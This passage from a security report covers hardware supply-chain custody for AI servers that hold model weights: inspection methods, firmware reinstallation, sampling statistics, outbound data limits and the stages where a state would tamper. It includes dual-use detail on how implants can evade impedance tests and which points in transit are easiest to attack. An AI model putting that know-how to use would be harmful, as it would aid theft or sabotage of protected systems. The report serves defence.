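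For all six configurations, the correctly built board was the closest match. With five capacitors in the design, the correct board scored 21 and a board with two extra capacitors scored 60. Most other mismatches scored above 1,000. The scores were much closer for a capacitor on a neighboring power line, where the correct board scored 30 and a board without the capacitor scored 33. The results are promising, but they cover only one board design, and a compute tray is far more complex. The method also requires the manufacturer's design files and the approximate electrical properties of every part, which even the parts' makers may not know precisely.

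#### Implants that impedance tests miss

An attacker who knows about the test can try to hide an added chip from it. In a simulation, Zhu and colleagues placed the chip next to capacitors that steady the power supply. Measurements at a single point elsewhere on the board were at best 52.3 percent accurate, barely better than guessing. Measuring between two points on either side of the chip worked much better, but accuracy fell to 59.3 percent when the points were at opposite ends of the network.

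More capacitors made detection harder still. A board with four GPUs that each use over a kilowatt presumably needs many capacitors, so the method may do worse on AI servers than on hobbyist boards. Covering the whole tray would also take many measurements, because n contact points require (n² + n)/2. Six points need 21 measurements, and 40 would need 820. The team measured one of the more than 30 separate power supplies on the PC motherboard.

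The test can also miss an implant that doesn't connect to the board's power network, such as one with its own battery or one that draws power from a data signal. Zhu and colleagues argue that a long-lasting battery would be large enough for an inspector to see, and they knew of no reported attack of either kind. They did not study changes made only inside a chip. They recommend combining the test with other methods.

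Shaygan Tabar and colleagues note that relatively little research on detecting tampering has been published, partly because companies keep their methods secret and some of the uses are sensitive. Better evidence may therefore exist in private. A buyer can't rely on unpublished results, but it can run its own trial. One team could alter a few trays and mix them with genuine ones, and another team could try to find the altered ones.

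### The SL5 requirements

Two controls in the SL5 Standard apply directly to delivered hardware. Under SR-5(2), Thiergart and colleagues call for organizations to test a sample of AI accelerators before acceptance, to make sure that their security features work:

- The host computer tries to read the accelerator's protected memory and must fail.
- The accelerator produces an attestation, which the tester verifies cryptographically.
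- The tester offers the accelerator unsigned code, and the accelerator must reject it.

These tests are useful even if nobody has tampered with the shipment, because a feature can be switched off or badly implemented. They are weaker evidence against an implant, because a doctored accelerator might pass all three or not be in the sample. The control does not set a sample size. Buyers should therefore run the quick electronic checks on every accelerator, as the NSA advises for whole devices, and use the sample for tests that take longer.

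In SR-10, which covers physical inspection, the standard calls for inspecting critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterward, at intervals each organization sets. Techniques include X-rays, material analysis and electrical testing. NIST's underlying text lists events that should prompt an inspection, including changes in a part's packaging, specifications, factory location or seller. A rack from a new subcontractor would therefore deserve more attention than one from a familiar subcontractor.

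Periodic inspection can catch changes that insiders or repair crews make after delivery. It can also find implants that the first inspection missed, if methods have improved since. Photographs, X-rays and impedance curves from the first inspection make later ones much more useful, so the buyer should keep them where data hall staff cannot alter them. But each inspection requires taking a working tray out of service and opening it.

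### Firmware reinstallation and release

Even if a tray passes every check, staff should replace its firmware with copies that the buyer obtained directly from the manufacturers. This removes malicious firmware that the checks missed. Staff should save the delivered firmware first, because erasing it would destroy any evidence of an attack.

The work extends beyond the main board because the baseboard management controller, network adapters, drives, GPUs and power shelves all contain firmware, and an attacker needs only one that the staff overlook. The normal update program may also be unreliable, since it often depends on the firmware already in the device. Malicious firmware could report a successful update and keep itself in place. Where the hardware allows it, technicians can write directly to the memory chip with an external programmer and read the contents back. This may be impossible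 for accelerators, because the SL5 Standard requires them to accept only manufacturer-signed firmware. The buyer then has to rely on the chip's own verification.

Reinstallation cannot help if the manufacturer's official firmware is malicious, as with the ZBT routers. It can also install compromised firmware if someone has tampered with the buyer's copies. Two employees should therefore download the files separately, verify the signatures and compare the hashes before anyone carries the files into the staging area.

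New firmware changes the measurements that the TPM records, so staff have to repeat the attestation and save the result as the new baseline. They then lock the settings. In its guide, the NSA recommends setting firmware passwords, locking the boot order, and keeping Secure Boot and the TPM on. It also recommends using monitoring software to check Secure Boot after every start.

Two people should sign the release and stay with the rack until it is in the data hall. If the rack has to wait overnight, it should go back into the staging area or another locked room, because leaving it in a corridor would undo much of the benefit of the inspection. After installation, a final challenge to each tray's chips confirms that the installed trays are the ones that passed.

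### Spare and repaired parts

A spare part should go through the same process as a new server, starting with its own seal and certificate. Staff can test it on arrival, put it in a sealed bag and lock it away, but they should repeat the electronic checks when they take it out, because it may have been in storage for months. A technician rushing to replace a failed tray will want to skip the repeat checks, so the buyer needs enough tested spares close at hand.

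Repaired parts warrant more suspicion than new ones because repair staff had good reason to open them and may know which customer they belong to. Zhu et al. and Safa et al. both include repair among the stages at which an attacker could alter a board. If the buyer photographed and measured the board before sending it away, inspectors can check whether the changes match the repair report. Destroying and replacing a cheap part may cost less than inspecting it.

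Replacing a component makes the server's platform certificate out of date, and the next check will fail unless someone updates the record. Boyens and colleagues tried or described several solutions. The owner can issue its own delta certificate for the change. With Intel's program, the administrator uploads the new configuration and Intel's system generates new records. For Dell servers, Dell technicians create a new list with special tools, and Dell signs it.

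Each solution lets somebody make a changed server look legitimate. Someone other than the person who replaces a part should therefore sign for it, after looking at the part and its test results.

### Attack types and the tests that could find them

The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence in this section, not measured detection rates. They assume that inspectors examine the affected part and have a reference to compare it with. The last column rates whether reinstalling the firmware would remove the threat.

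| Attack | Electronic checks | Weighing | Optical comparison | X-ray | Impedance | Firmware reinstallation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute tray with a copied label | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| Network card swapped for one with another serial number | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Possible | Only if the threat is in its firmware |
| Visible chip added to the board and powered by it | No | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Likely | No |
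| Implant hidden in a connector or under a chip | No | Unlikely | No | Likely | Possible | No |
| Implant with its own battery | No | Possible | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | No |
| Genuine root-of-trust chip moved to a doctored board | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| Altered firmware on genuine hardware | Possible | No | No | No | No | Likely |
| Circuit changed inside a chip | No | No | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
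| Implant that the manufacturer put in every unit, including the reference | No | No | No | Unlikely | No | No |

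## Whether custody can stay unbroken for tens of thousands of servers

The seals and tests described so far work on one crate or one tray at a time. A frontier developer may buy tens of thousands of trays, and there is a simple argument that custody can't stay unbroken for that many:

1. Every server passes through several handovers.
2. Some handovers will go wrong, because people forget signatures and equipment breaks.
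3. The buyer often can't tell such an accident from an attack.
4. One altered server is enough to steal the model.

If all of this is true, a large buyer will always have some servers it can't vouch for, and any of them could leak the weights. Handovers are clearly numerous and sometimes go wrong. Whether accidents look like attacks, and whether one compromised server is enough to leak the weights, depends more on how the buyer sets up its records and network.

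### Handovers in a fleet of 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a developer orders 100,000 accelerators. At 72 per rack and 4 per tray, that makes about 1,389 racks and 25,000 compute trays. A rack might go from the factory to a trucker, a cargo handler, an airline, a second cargo handler, customs, another trucker, a warehouse and the data center's staff, which is eight handovers. Suppose also that one handover in 10,000 breaks custody.

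| | Trays shipped singly | Sealed racks |
|---|---|---|
| Handovers | 200,000 | 11,112 |
| Expected custody breaks | 20 | 1.1 |
| Chance of no break at all | about 1 in 500 million | 33% |
| Trays in doubt, on average | 20 | 20 |
| Fault rate needed for a 95% chance of no break | 1 in 3.9 million | 1 in 217,000 |

Shipping whole racks is an easy improvement, since manufacturers already assemble and test them at the factory. The buyer then has one or two incidents to investigate instead of 20. The average number of trays in doubt doesn't fall, though, because each break in custody affects all 18 trays in a crate.

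Replacement trays don't get this benefit because they arrive one at a time. If 3 percent of the trays fail each year, the 750 replacements go through 6,000 handovers in total, which gives 0.6 expected breaks a year. Within two years, replacements would add about as many expected breaks as the original delivery.

The rate of one in 10,000 is invented and looks optimistic next to Johnston's finding that about 2 percent of inspected seals are doubtful. If inspectors check one seal per rack on arrival, a 2 percent rate gives about 28 doubtful racks, which together hold about 500 trays. If each new holder checks the seal, there will be about 222 doubtful results across the eight handovers. The buyer has to treat each one as a possible custody break until somebody explains it.

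An enclosure that stays on after delivery could cover later repairs too. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data center accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, for a basic version that operators could deploy within one to three years. This estimate covers only development, not fitting the enclosure to 25,000 trays.

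### Telling accidents from attacks

Faults happen even in very small and careful programs. The Domain Name System translates internet names into numeric addresses, and a cryptographic key at its root lets computers check that the answers are genuine. IANA, which manages the root, stores this key in hardware security modules (devices built to store keys) and keeps the modules in safes.

In February 2020, one day before a planned ceremony to use the key, staff found that a mechanism protecting the safes was malfunctioning, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). A locksmith had to drill into the safe. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) reports that the job took two days instead of the expected few hours.

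This fault did not have to break custody, even though drilling into a safe looks like theft, because the staff knew who was drilling and why. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) covers the similar case of a lost combination. An administrator and a witness must be present when someone forces the safe open, and the participants check the contents and sign the logs.

A server buyer can explain some faults in the same way. If a strap arrives damaged, but a light sensor's signed record shows that the inside of the crate stayed dark and a camera shows a forklift catching the strap, the damage was probably accidental. If evidence like this clears nine in ten of the 28 doubtful racks, about three remain, with some 50 trays, which is few enough for inspectors to take apart.

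Manufacturers can also warn buyers about harmless signs that might look like tampering. Thales, which makes hardware security modules, asks customers to check that the tamper-evident bag is intact and has the right serial number. Thales' *Verifying the Integrity of Your Shipment* adds that a new module's log contains entries from before shipping, including two login attempts during a factory test. Without that warning, a careful customer might mistake these entries for evidence of an intrusion.

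Some doubts about custody will remain, so the buyer needs a rule for handling them. IANA has one for recovery key shares, the pieces of a backup key that volunteers hold. If a share comes back without enough evidence that the chain of custody held, staff should consider it compromised, even without proof of tampering.

The rule would be expensive for servers if it meant scrapping a rack, but the buyer could use the rack for other work. Under the SL5 Standard, systems that don't need direct access to the protected weights run outside the Weight Enclaves. Moving three racks outside would remove about 0.2 percent of the fleet from the enclaves. The buyer therefore doesn't need 1,389 perfect records, as long as racks with unexplained breaks never receive the weights.

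This rule only helps when someone notices a break in custody. A team working for a state would try to leave a seal that passes inspection, so the altered tray may well be in a rack with a clean record.

### Inspecting a sample

A buyer that can't open every tray can open a random sample. If k trays are altered, and inspectors examine a fraction f of the fleet and never make a mistake, the chance of missing all the altered trays is about

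(1 − f)^k

Inspecting 10 percent of the fleet misses a single altered tray 90 percent of the time. If 100 trays were altered, the same sample would almost certainly catch at least one, because the chance of missing all of them is about 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 0.00003.

Real inspections also miss some altered trays. If an inspection detects an altered tray with probability d, the formula becomes (1 − fd)^k. The table shows how many of the 25,000 trays the buyer must inspect for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered tray.

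| Altered trays | Perfect inspection | 90% detection | 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,750 | Impossible with one inspection per tray | Impossible with one inspection per tray |
| 10 | 6,500 | 7,200 | 12,900 |
| 100 | 740 | 820 | 1,480 |

Sampling makes more sense for checking compliance with treaties than for catching spies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes routinely inspecting a random sample of the tamper-evident enclosures around monitoring devices in data centers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes random visits to check that the registered owners of AI chips still control them and that the chips show no signs of tampering. A modest sample would probably expose a country that had tampered with thousands of chips, but it could miss a spy who altered only one tray.

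No affordable sample will reliably find a single altered tray, but sampling still has some value against the spy. It discourages an attacker from altering hundreds of trays to make sure some end up near the weights, and it can reveal a faulty production batch.

### Inspecting every tray

Suppose the buyer inspects all 25,000 trays instead, and one is altered. The inspection detects an altered tray 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags a genuine one 1 percent of the time. About 250 genuine trays will fail. The chance that any particular alarm is real is

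0.9 / (0.9 + 250) ≈ 0.4%

Inspectors who have already cleared 200 genuine trays will probably expect the next one to be genuine too.

A second test helps a lot if its errors are independent of those of the first. With the same error rates, it would cut the false alarms from 250 to 2.5, and each remaining alarm would have about a 24 percent chance of being real. The chance of catching the altered tray would fall from 90 to 81 percent, because the tray would have to fail both tests. But the errors may not be independent. If the manufacturer has legitimately changed a part, trays with the new part could fail both the comparison with photographs and the electrical measurement.

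Inspecting every tray would take a lot of labor, but it is possible. If two people need four hours to open, photograph, X-ray and measure a tray, inspecting the whole fleet would take 200,000 person-hours, or a year's work for 100 people. At $100 an hour, that would cost $20 million. By comparison, two loads stolen in 2026 had a combined reported value of over $24 million.

Time and trust are bigger obstacles than money. Finishing in one month would take 1,200 inspectors, and the buyer would have to vet all of them. Each of the 25,000 inspections also gives an inspector a legitimate reason to open a tray, which a dishonest inspector could use to install an implant.

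### Automatic checks on every server

Electronic checks scale much better because software can run them on every machine. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, has one of the best-documented examples.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the company's process as designed in 2024. At the factory, staff list the server's components and take high-resolution images of them, then seal the server and activate a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams compare data from independent sources while an outside observer watches. If the server passes, Apple issues a certificate for its keys. Customers' devices send data only to servers that have this certificate.

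A batch can include thousands of servers. According to Apple (2026), a toolkit runs the same five checks on each server, and a server must pass all five to get a certificate. People from three separate Apple teams must take part in each session, and they also confirm that the offline modules that sign certificates haven't issued any outside these sessions. Because a corrupted toolkit could approve every doctored server in a batch, the session begins with a check that the toolkit is an approved version. Staff can also repeat a single check by hand.

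Apple's stated requirements include an appropriate chain of custody over the hardware's entire life. The accounting firm EY examined the process and concluded that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. This is good evidence that a company can run a custody process on thousands of machines without abandoning it when deadlines are tight.

EY's report is weaker evidence about attacks by a state. EY did not assess physical security at the three companies that host some of Apple's servers, and it listed persistent, well-resourced attackers among the reasons such controls can fail. The report also gives no figures for how many servers failed a check or how many altered servers the process would catch.

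Apple originally used only servers with its own chips, which gave it unusual control over manufacturing. An AI developer that buys NVIDIA racks is closer to Apple's position in its newer arrangement with Google. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes Apple's tamper-evident ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. Where a compromised component could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker who subverts one vendor's chip still has to get past the other's. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections when it announced the arrangement.

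Automation also reduces false alarms. A signature is either valid or invalid, so a server that hasn't been tampered with should almost never fail because of an ambiguous result, as it can with a physical seal. Most failures will probably come from clerical errors. Physical inspection is still necessary to find chips that don't report an identifier.

### Whether one altered server is enough

For some purposes, an attacker needs only one compromised server. In 2010, an NSA manager writing about intercepted shipments described a single beacon that gave the agency a way into the surrounding network.

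Copying a model's weights may require implants in more than one tray. If an operator spreads 2 terabytes of weights evenly over the 18 trays of a rack, each tray holds about 111 gigabytes, and an implant that can read only its own tray's memory gets only that part. It could get the rest if the tray's drives hold a complete copy, if the operator loads different parts onto the tray over time, or if the tray can request the other parts from storage.

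The operator can make each of these harder. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators in a Weight Enclave to encrypt everything they send one another, so an implant that taps the cables between trays would see only encrypted data. The operator could also avoid keeping full copies on the trays and refuse requests for parts of the model that a tray doesn't need. These two restrictions won't suit every workload, and an implant that controls the tray's processors could still make requests that look legitimate.

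Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker might physically compromise a few servers unnoticed, so it designed its service to make one altered server of limited use. A customer's device encrypts each request so that only a small group of servers can read it, and an outside relay hides the customer's internet address. The system that chooses the group doesn't know who the customer is, so the attacker can't steer a particular person's requests to the altered server. To target someone, the attacker would need to compromise many servers, which would be more expensive and more likely to be discovered.

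This works because different customers' requests go to different servers. Spreading requests this way protects customers but not model weights. An operator usually loads the same weights onto many racks, so an altered server can still copy whatever part of the model it holds.

### Strict custody for a few machines

The root key program shows how strict custody can be when only a few devices need protection. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate a module that holds the key. The officers come from separate organizations unaffiliated with those that manage the root.

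IANA staff compare a new module's serial number and the number on its tamper-evident bag with information that the manufacturer sends separately. The 2022 procedure requires at least four people at this acceptance test and nine at the later ceremony that puts the module into service.

According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026), the February 2026 ceremony introduced one backup module and signed the next quarter's keys. The agenda allowed about five hours. Three cameras filmed the ceremony, and three filmed the acceptance test. Old modules stay under control until they are destroyed, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) includes a certificate for the destruction of two in August.

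Nine people for five hours is 45 person-hours for one module. This figure includes the key signing but not the acceptance test, so it is a rough guide. The same effort for each of 25,000 trays would take about 1.1 million person-hours, or a year's work for more than 560 people. For each of 1,389 racks, it would take about 31 people a year, which a buyer could afford. However, watching a crate would not reveal a chip hidden inside a tray.

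The program also has to consider how many of its own people might be dishonest. The Root Zone KSK Operator (2025) assumes that 5 percent of its trusted people are, and aims for less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding a group that could misuse the key together. The 2022 staffing figures show how this can work at one facility:

- The conspirators need a ceremony administrator, an internal witness and a controller for each of two safes. There are two people in each of these four roles, so the chance that a given role includes someone dishonest is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent.
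- They also need three of the seven officers. The chance that at least three are dishonest is about 0.38 percent.
- The chance of all of this together is 0.0975⁴ × 0.0038, or about one in 3 million.

A two-person rule for freight offers much less protection. If 5 percent of workers were dishonest and a random pair handled each of the 11,112 rack handovers, about 28 handovers would have two dishonest people. At 1 percent, about one would. With teams of four, the expected number of handovers where everyone is dishonest would be 0.07 at the 5 percent rate. These calculations assume that dishonest people are scattered at random, but a state would try to place its recruits together.

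An AI developer could therefore save the strictest custody for the machines that the others depend on. These might be the modules that hold signing keys, the devices that control what leaves a Weight Enclave, and the encryptors that link separate sites. Thiergart and colleagues already require two encryptors in series on each link between sites, each from a different supplier, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic.

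Unbroken custody is realistic for a group of, say, 40 such devices. If each device changes hands eight times and one handover in 10,000 goes wrong, there is a 97 percent chance of no custody break. Spending 45 person-hours on each device would take 1,800 hours, less than one person's working year.

### A limit on what can leave

The developer can also assume that some of the 25,000 trays have been altered, and try to stop them from sending the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues call for a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. The limit should still work if an attacker has evaded every other safeguard undetected.

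The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the rate. For weights of 2 terabytes:

| Limit on outbound data | Attacker uses all of it | Attacker uses 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days | 231 days |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 231 days | 63 years |

An attacker who used the whole allowance would block the enclave's normal output, and somebody would notice, so the 1 percent column may be more realistic for a hidden implant. But the attacker might accept a compressed, less accurate copy, and one a quarter of the size would take a quarter of the time.

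Because the limit on outgoing data applies to the whole enclave, 20 altered trays can't send data out any faster than one. The buyer can therefore protect the weights from theft over the network without perfect custody of every tray, but it still needs very good custody of the few devices that enforce the limit.

The limit is practical only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it, an assumption the standard states. One megabyte per second is roughly 250,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, at four bytes each. That is ample for a research team but could be too little for a company with millions of customers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the traffic by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or combining results inside it. They list the specific limits as an open question.

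The limit protects smaller secrets much less. SL5 also covers research and software that could help a rival build a comparable model. Ten megabytes of code could leave in ten seconds at the full 1 megabyte per second, or in under 17 minutes at 1 percent of that rate. The limit also doesn't stop an implant from sabotaging training.

An implant might avoid the network and use a radio, as the one in the Ledger wallets did. The standard therefore requires shielded racks for systems in Weight Enclaves that process protected models. The shielding must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of 10 billion. An open rack door would presumably let much more through, so the shielding is less effective during maintenance.

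Data can also leave on physical media. Transfers that exceed the limit have to travel on encrypted drives, which need their own custody records. An altered tray could also save the weights to its internal storage, and they would then leave the enclave when a technician removed the tray for repair. Before any tray leaves, the operator should therefore remove its storage to keep or destroy, and check the tray for added memory.

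## The break points a capable state would target

A state that wants to alter an AI server can choose where on the route to do it, but must weigh the risk of getting caught. Tony Sager, who used to look for software flaws at the NSA, told Krebs (2018) that a state that dominates a technology could plant something in its circuitry. He said the state would then run a greater risk of exposure, and often couldn't be sure that its target would use the altered product.

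### What makes a stage attractive

Five questions help to compare the stages:

- How long can someone work on the equipment unobserved?
- Does the holder know which buyer will receive it?
- Can the state legally order the holder to cooperate and keep quiet?
- How many units can an attacker reach there?
- How likely are later checks to miss the change?

Money is less of a constraint. Margin Research's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) repeats cost estimates by the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang, which range from the low tens of thousands of dollars for an implant wired into a chip's package to several hundred thousand for one in a package about the size of the chip. Either would take less than 0.1 percent of the $1 billion budget assumed under SL5.

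Altering many units can be a disadvantage because it raises the risk of discovery. Suppose each altered tray has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being discovered. The risk that at least one is found is 0.1 percent for one tray, about 10 percent for 100 trays, and 63 percent for 1,000. One published discovery would also prompt other buyers to look for the same implant.

The ratings below are judgments that assume an American developer uses the checks described so far. Rank 1 is the stage most attractive to the attacking state. "Legal power" means that the state can order whoever holds the equipment to cooperate.

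| Stage | Time alone | Holder knows the buyer | Units within reach | Chance that later checks miss the change | Rank without legal power | Rank with legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board and component makers | Months | Rarely | Thousands | High | 5 | 4 |
| Assembly plant | Days | Often | Thousands | Fairly high | 4 | 2 |
| Integrator or reseller | Hours or days | Yes | Hundreds | Medium | 1 | 3 |
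| Airports and customs | Hours | From the paperwork | A few crates | Medium | 6 | 1 |
| Warehouses and staging areas | Nights or weeks | Usually | Hundreds | Medium, but high after the acceptance test | 3 | 6 |
| Spare and returned parts | Weeks | Usually, for returns | A few at a time | High if staff skip checks | 2 | 5 |

Record systems and staff are not in the table because a state could use them to help an attack at any stage.

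### Makers of boards and minor components

Victory Giant, a company in Guangdong, China, supplies NVIDIA with circuit boards. Its share of worldwide revenue from boards for AI and high-performance computing rose from 1.7 percent in 2024 to 13.8 percent in the first half of 2025, according to Xu, in *Chinese circuit-board supplier Victory Giant jumps 57% in Hong Kong share debut*. There is no public evidence that it has altered a board for anyone, but RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights points out that governments can require suppliers to cooperate by law, or make secret agreements with them.

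The harm a doctored component could do depends on the data it can reach. That question is central to a dispute over optical transceivers, the modules that convert electrical signals into light for the fibers between racks. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was drafting a ban on new Chinese transceiver models, partly to prevent data theft. Hindustan Times' *Why is the US planning to ban new Chinese data center models?* quotes Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy expert, as telling Reuters that transceivers "definitely pose a risk" and that the US should secure the supply chain while the industry is still expanding.

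Quinn's *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers* argues that transceivers are poor tools for spying because large cloud companies encrypt traffic before it reaches them and they have no outside management connection. A doctored transceiver might scramble the data but couldn't read it, store it or send it elsewhere. Quinn accepts that sabotage is possible. Researchers have built a working chip with a hidden malicious circuit that even a diligent tester would never trigger.

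Quinn has the better argument about spying, as long as the operator encrypts the traffic first. Sabotage still matters to an AI developer, because a module that failed during a training run could waste days of work.

The same reasoning applies to other parts. The Yeshiva World's *Administration Weighs Ban on Chinese Data Center Equipment in Critical U.S. Infrastructure* reports that officials are also examining cooling fans, power meters and chips. A fan has no access to model weights, but a baseboard management controller can interfere with the software that handles them. Buyers should therefore encrypt data before it reaches minor components and spend their laboratory budget on parts that handle unencrypted data or control the machine.

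Since October 13, 2026, the FCC has also refused to authorize certain products with "logic-bearing components" from companies on its list of security risks. The first two products it blocked contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) notes that manufacturers have no central list of the companies whose components trigger the ban. The rule may keep out some suspect suppliers, but it cannot reveal whether a part from an approved supplier has been altered.

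Encryption doesn't protect the weights in processors and memory, which have to handle them in readable form. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data center that rival states would both have to trust. The states would need confidence that no company in the chip supply chain, such as NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron or Intel, had introduced a vulnerability, and it is unclear how they could get that confidence. Open-source processors are easier to examine but far slower. The US government's Trusted Foundry program uses vetted staff to make chips under close control, but Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies can use it only when they work for the government.

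### The assembly plant

At the assembly plant, many people have a legitimate reason to open a server or load its firmware. Schneier (2019) estimates in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust* that thousands of people could each slip a backdoor into a finished product while acting alone. Plant staff may also know which customer a server is for, especially if the order has a special configuration.

Buyers can send representatives to watch production. Margin Research considers this useful against cheap substitute parts but not against an advanced attacker. Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, is stricter. Sager told Krebs that Sandia assumes someone in the process may be working for an adversary, so nobody can approve a part alone or have unobserved control over any part of the system. A server buyer could ask for the same rule where workers assemble its trays, and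 keep its own photographs of each board.

This would hinder a single recruited worker. It would be much less effective against a plant whose managers cooperate with a state, because they could assign the watchers and put the implant in before anyone took the photographs.

Test laboratories are a smaller concern, because a sample in a laboratory would help a state study a design, but the state would still have to reach the servers that the buyer receives. FCC chair Brendan Carr said 82 percent of electronics were tested in China in 2025, and that laboratories often receive confidential information months before a product's release. The 82 percent covers phones, cameras and computers, so it doesn't show how many AI servers are tested there. The FCC has voted to bar Chinese laboratories from this testing from December 2028, according to The Straits Times' *US agency votes to ban all Chinese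 labs from testing US electronics*.

### Integrators and resellers

An integrator's staff know who the buyer is, open trays as part of their job, and may have authority to sign for replaced parts. An integrator would therefore probably be one of the best targets for a state without legal power over any company on the route. The state could try to recruit one technician or buy a small firm.

States have put a lot of effort into reaching targets through their suppliers. RAND cites a Yahoo News report on Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's nuclear program. The operation behind it reportedly attacked five vendors and set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz enrichment plant.

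Buying complete racks directly from the manufacturer removes the integrator. If the buyer needs one, it can have its own employee watch each opening and compare each replaced part with the delta certificate. Thiergart and colleagues also call for reviews of suppliers' foreign ownership. A review might uncover a hostile owner, but it won't identify a technician someone recruited last month. The buyer's own employee could be dishonest too.

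### Airports and customs

Customs officers can legally open a crate, so a broken seal has an innocent explanation. This makes customs a very attractive place for their government to tamper with a shipment. RAND notes that states often gain access to people's devices at airports under the guise of a security inspection. It also cites news reports that someone was believed to have copied the contents of the laptop of Carlos Gutierrez, then US secretary of commerce, during a trip to China in 2007. Soviet intelligence probably altered the embassy typewriters at Soviet customs.

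Another state would usually have better options, because it would have to plant or bribe someone in a busy, guarded place, and that person would have only hours to work before the next flight.

The best protection is a route that avoids the territory of any state the buyer fears, preferably on direct flights. The buyer can also ask for an employee to attend inspections, and treat any opening the employee didn't witness as a custody break. However, a private company can't claim the diplomatic exemption that the NSA used in 1984, and every route must still go through customs in the country where the data center is.

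### Warehouses and staging areas

A crate may wait in a warehouse for weeks if the data center isn't ready. RAND says capable attackers can anonymously hire local criminals to get into a poorly protected site, with almost no risk to themselves. In one case it cites, attackers posing as night janitors installed keystroke recorders at a London bank. Altering a server without leaving marks takes more skill than that, but a warehouse intruder, like the janitors, would have plenty of time with nobody watching.

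The simplest precaution is not to ship a rack until there is somewhere to put it. If storage is unavoidable, the buyer should use its own locked room and alarm.

A staging area, where staff open trays as part of their job, is most vulnerable after the acceptance test. An implant added then is likely to stay in place until the next periodic inspection, which may be a year away. Installing each rack as soon as it passes the test leaves less time for tampering, but two dishonest inspectors could still add an implant.

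### Spare and returned parts

Spares get less attention than the original delivery because they arrive in small numbers, often when a technician is in a hurry. Margin Research considers cheap counterfeits and parts salvaged from electronic waste the most likely supply-chain problem. Most are not a security threat, but it says that some, including baseboard management controllers, sometimes could be. A buyer that accepts spares from unfamiliar dealers may also get used to odd markings and resoldered chips, and miss a deliberate alteration.

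In a keynote at a 2025 security conference, bunnie argued that ordinary parts fraud is also training people in skills that a later spy operation could use, according to Conference Intel's summary, *Perspectives on Trust in Hardware Supply Chains*. That seems plausible, though the summary gives no figures.

Failed trays are also a risk. RAND describes discarded storage that has not been wiped as an easy, low-risk opportunity for an attacker. A repair company that sends the same tray back knows where it is going.

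Some buyers might prefer a repaired tray from a pool that serves many customers. If a developer takes 10 percent of the trays in the pool, an attacker who alters one has only a 10 percent chance of reaching that developer. But the tray will have come from an unknown customer's data center, and the developer can't check its history. Neither kind of repaired tray is a good choice for racks that hold frontier weights.

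A better approach is to buy spares with the original order. For the earlier example of 25,000 trays with 750 failures a year, two years of spares would add 1,500 trays, or 6 percent, to the order. The spares could travel in the same sealed racks and go through the same tests as the other trays. When a tray fails, staff would replace it with a spare picked at random from the locked store. They would then either repair the failed tray and use it for less sensitive work, or destroy it.

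This is expensive, and the stock may run out if a batch has a shared fault. A warranty may also require returning failed parts. RAND describes how an attacker could deliberately disrupt an important service so that staff, hurrying to restore it, bypass their own defenses. The checks on a spare should therefore be just as strict during an outage, even if that keeps a rack idle for another day.

### Databases and signing keys

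A stolen signing key can make an altered server look genuine. Attackers have exploited other kinds of certificates in similar ways. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates for websites, and produced false ones that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users, according to RAND. Attackers have also repeatedly stolen or abused Microsoft's keys for signing software.

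The shipping database is also valuable because it may list which serial numbers are going to which customer. A state that can read it could use that information to identify which crate to open.

Manufacturers can guard their signing keys as strictly as IANA guards the root key, and both they and the buyer should restrict access to delivery schedules. These measures work well against thieves, but they don't protect the buyer from a government that orders the manufacturer to sign a false certificate, because authorized staff would then sign it using the normal procedure.

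### Staff with access

A state can recruit an employee who wouldn't knowingly help a foreign power. RAND explains that recruiters can pretend to work for someone else and invent a goal that the employee supports. For example, they might tell someone who thinks AI progress is too fast that helping them would slow it down. Recruiters can also use money or threats.

Thiergart and colleagues call for rescreening people in the most sensitive jobs every 13 months and for restrictions such as having to report foreign contacts. They acknowledge that private vetting is inherently limited and leave open whether companies need the government's help.

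Dividing the work may therefore be more reliable than trying to identify every disloyal person. The people who know where the sensitive racks will go shouldn't be the ones who open them. A state could still recruit one person from each group, but it would have to approach more people, any of whom might report it. Sager similarly told Krebs that there are other ways to detect attackers who have to bribe people and set up front companies.

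### Transit or factory

Sager thought attacks during distribution had been much more rewarding than attacks on components, because the attacker could choose particular machines and limit its exposure. The NSA's interception of network equipment fits this description. According to the document Schneier quotes, the agency knew the devices were going to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, and the implant unexpectedly gave it access to the country's mobile network as well.

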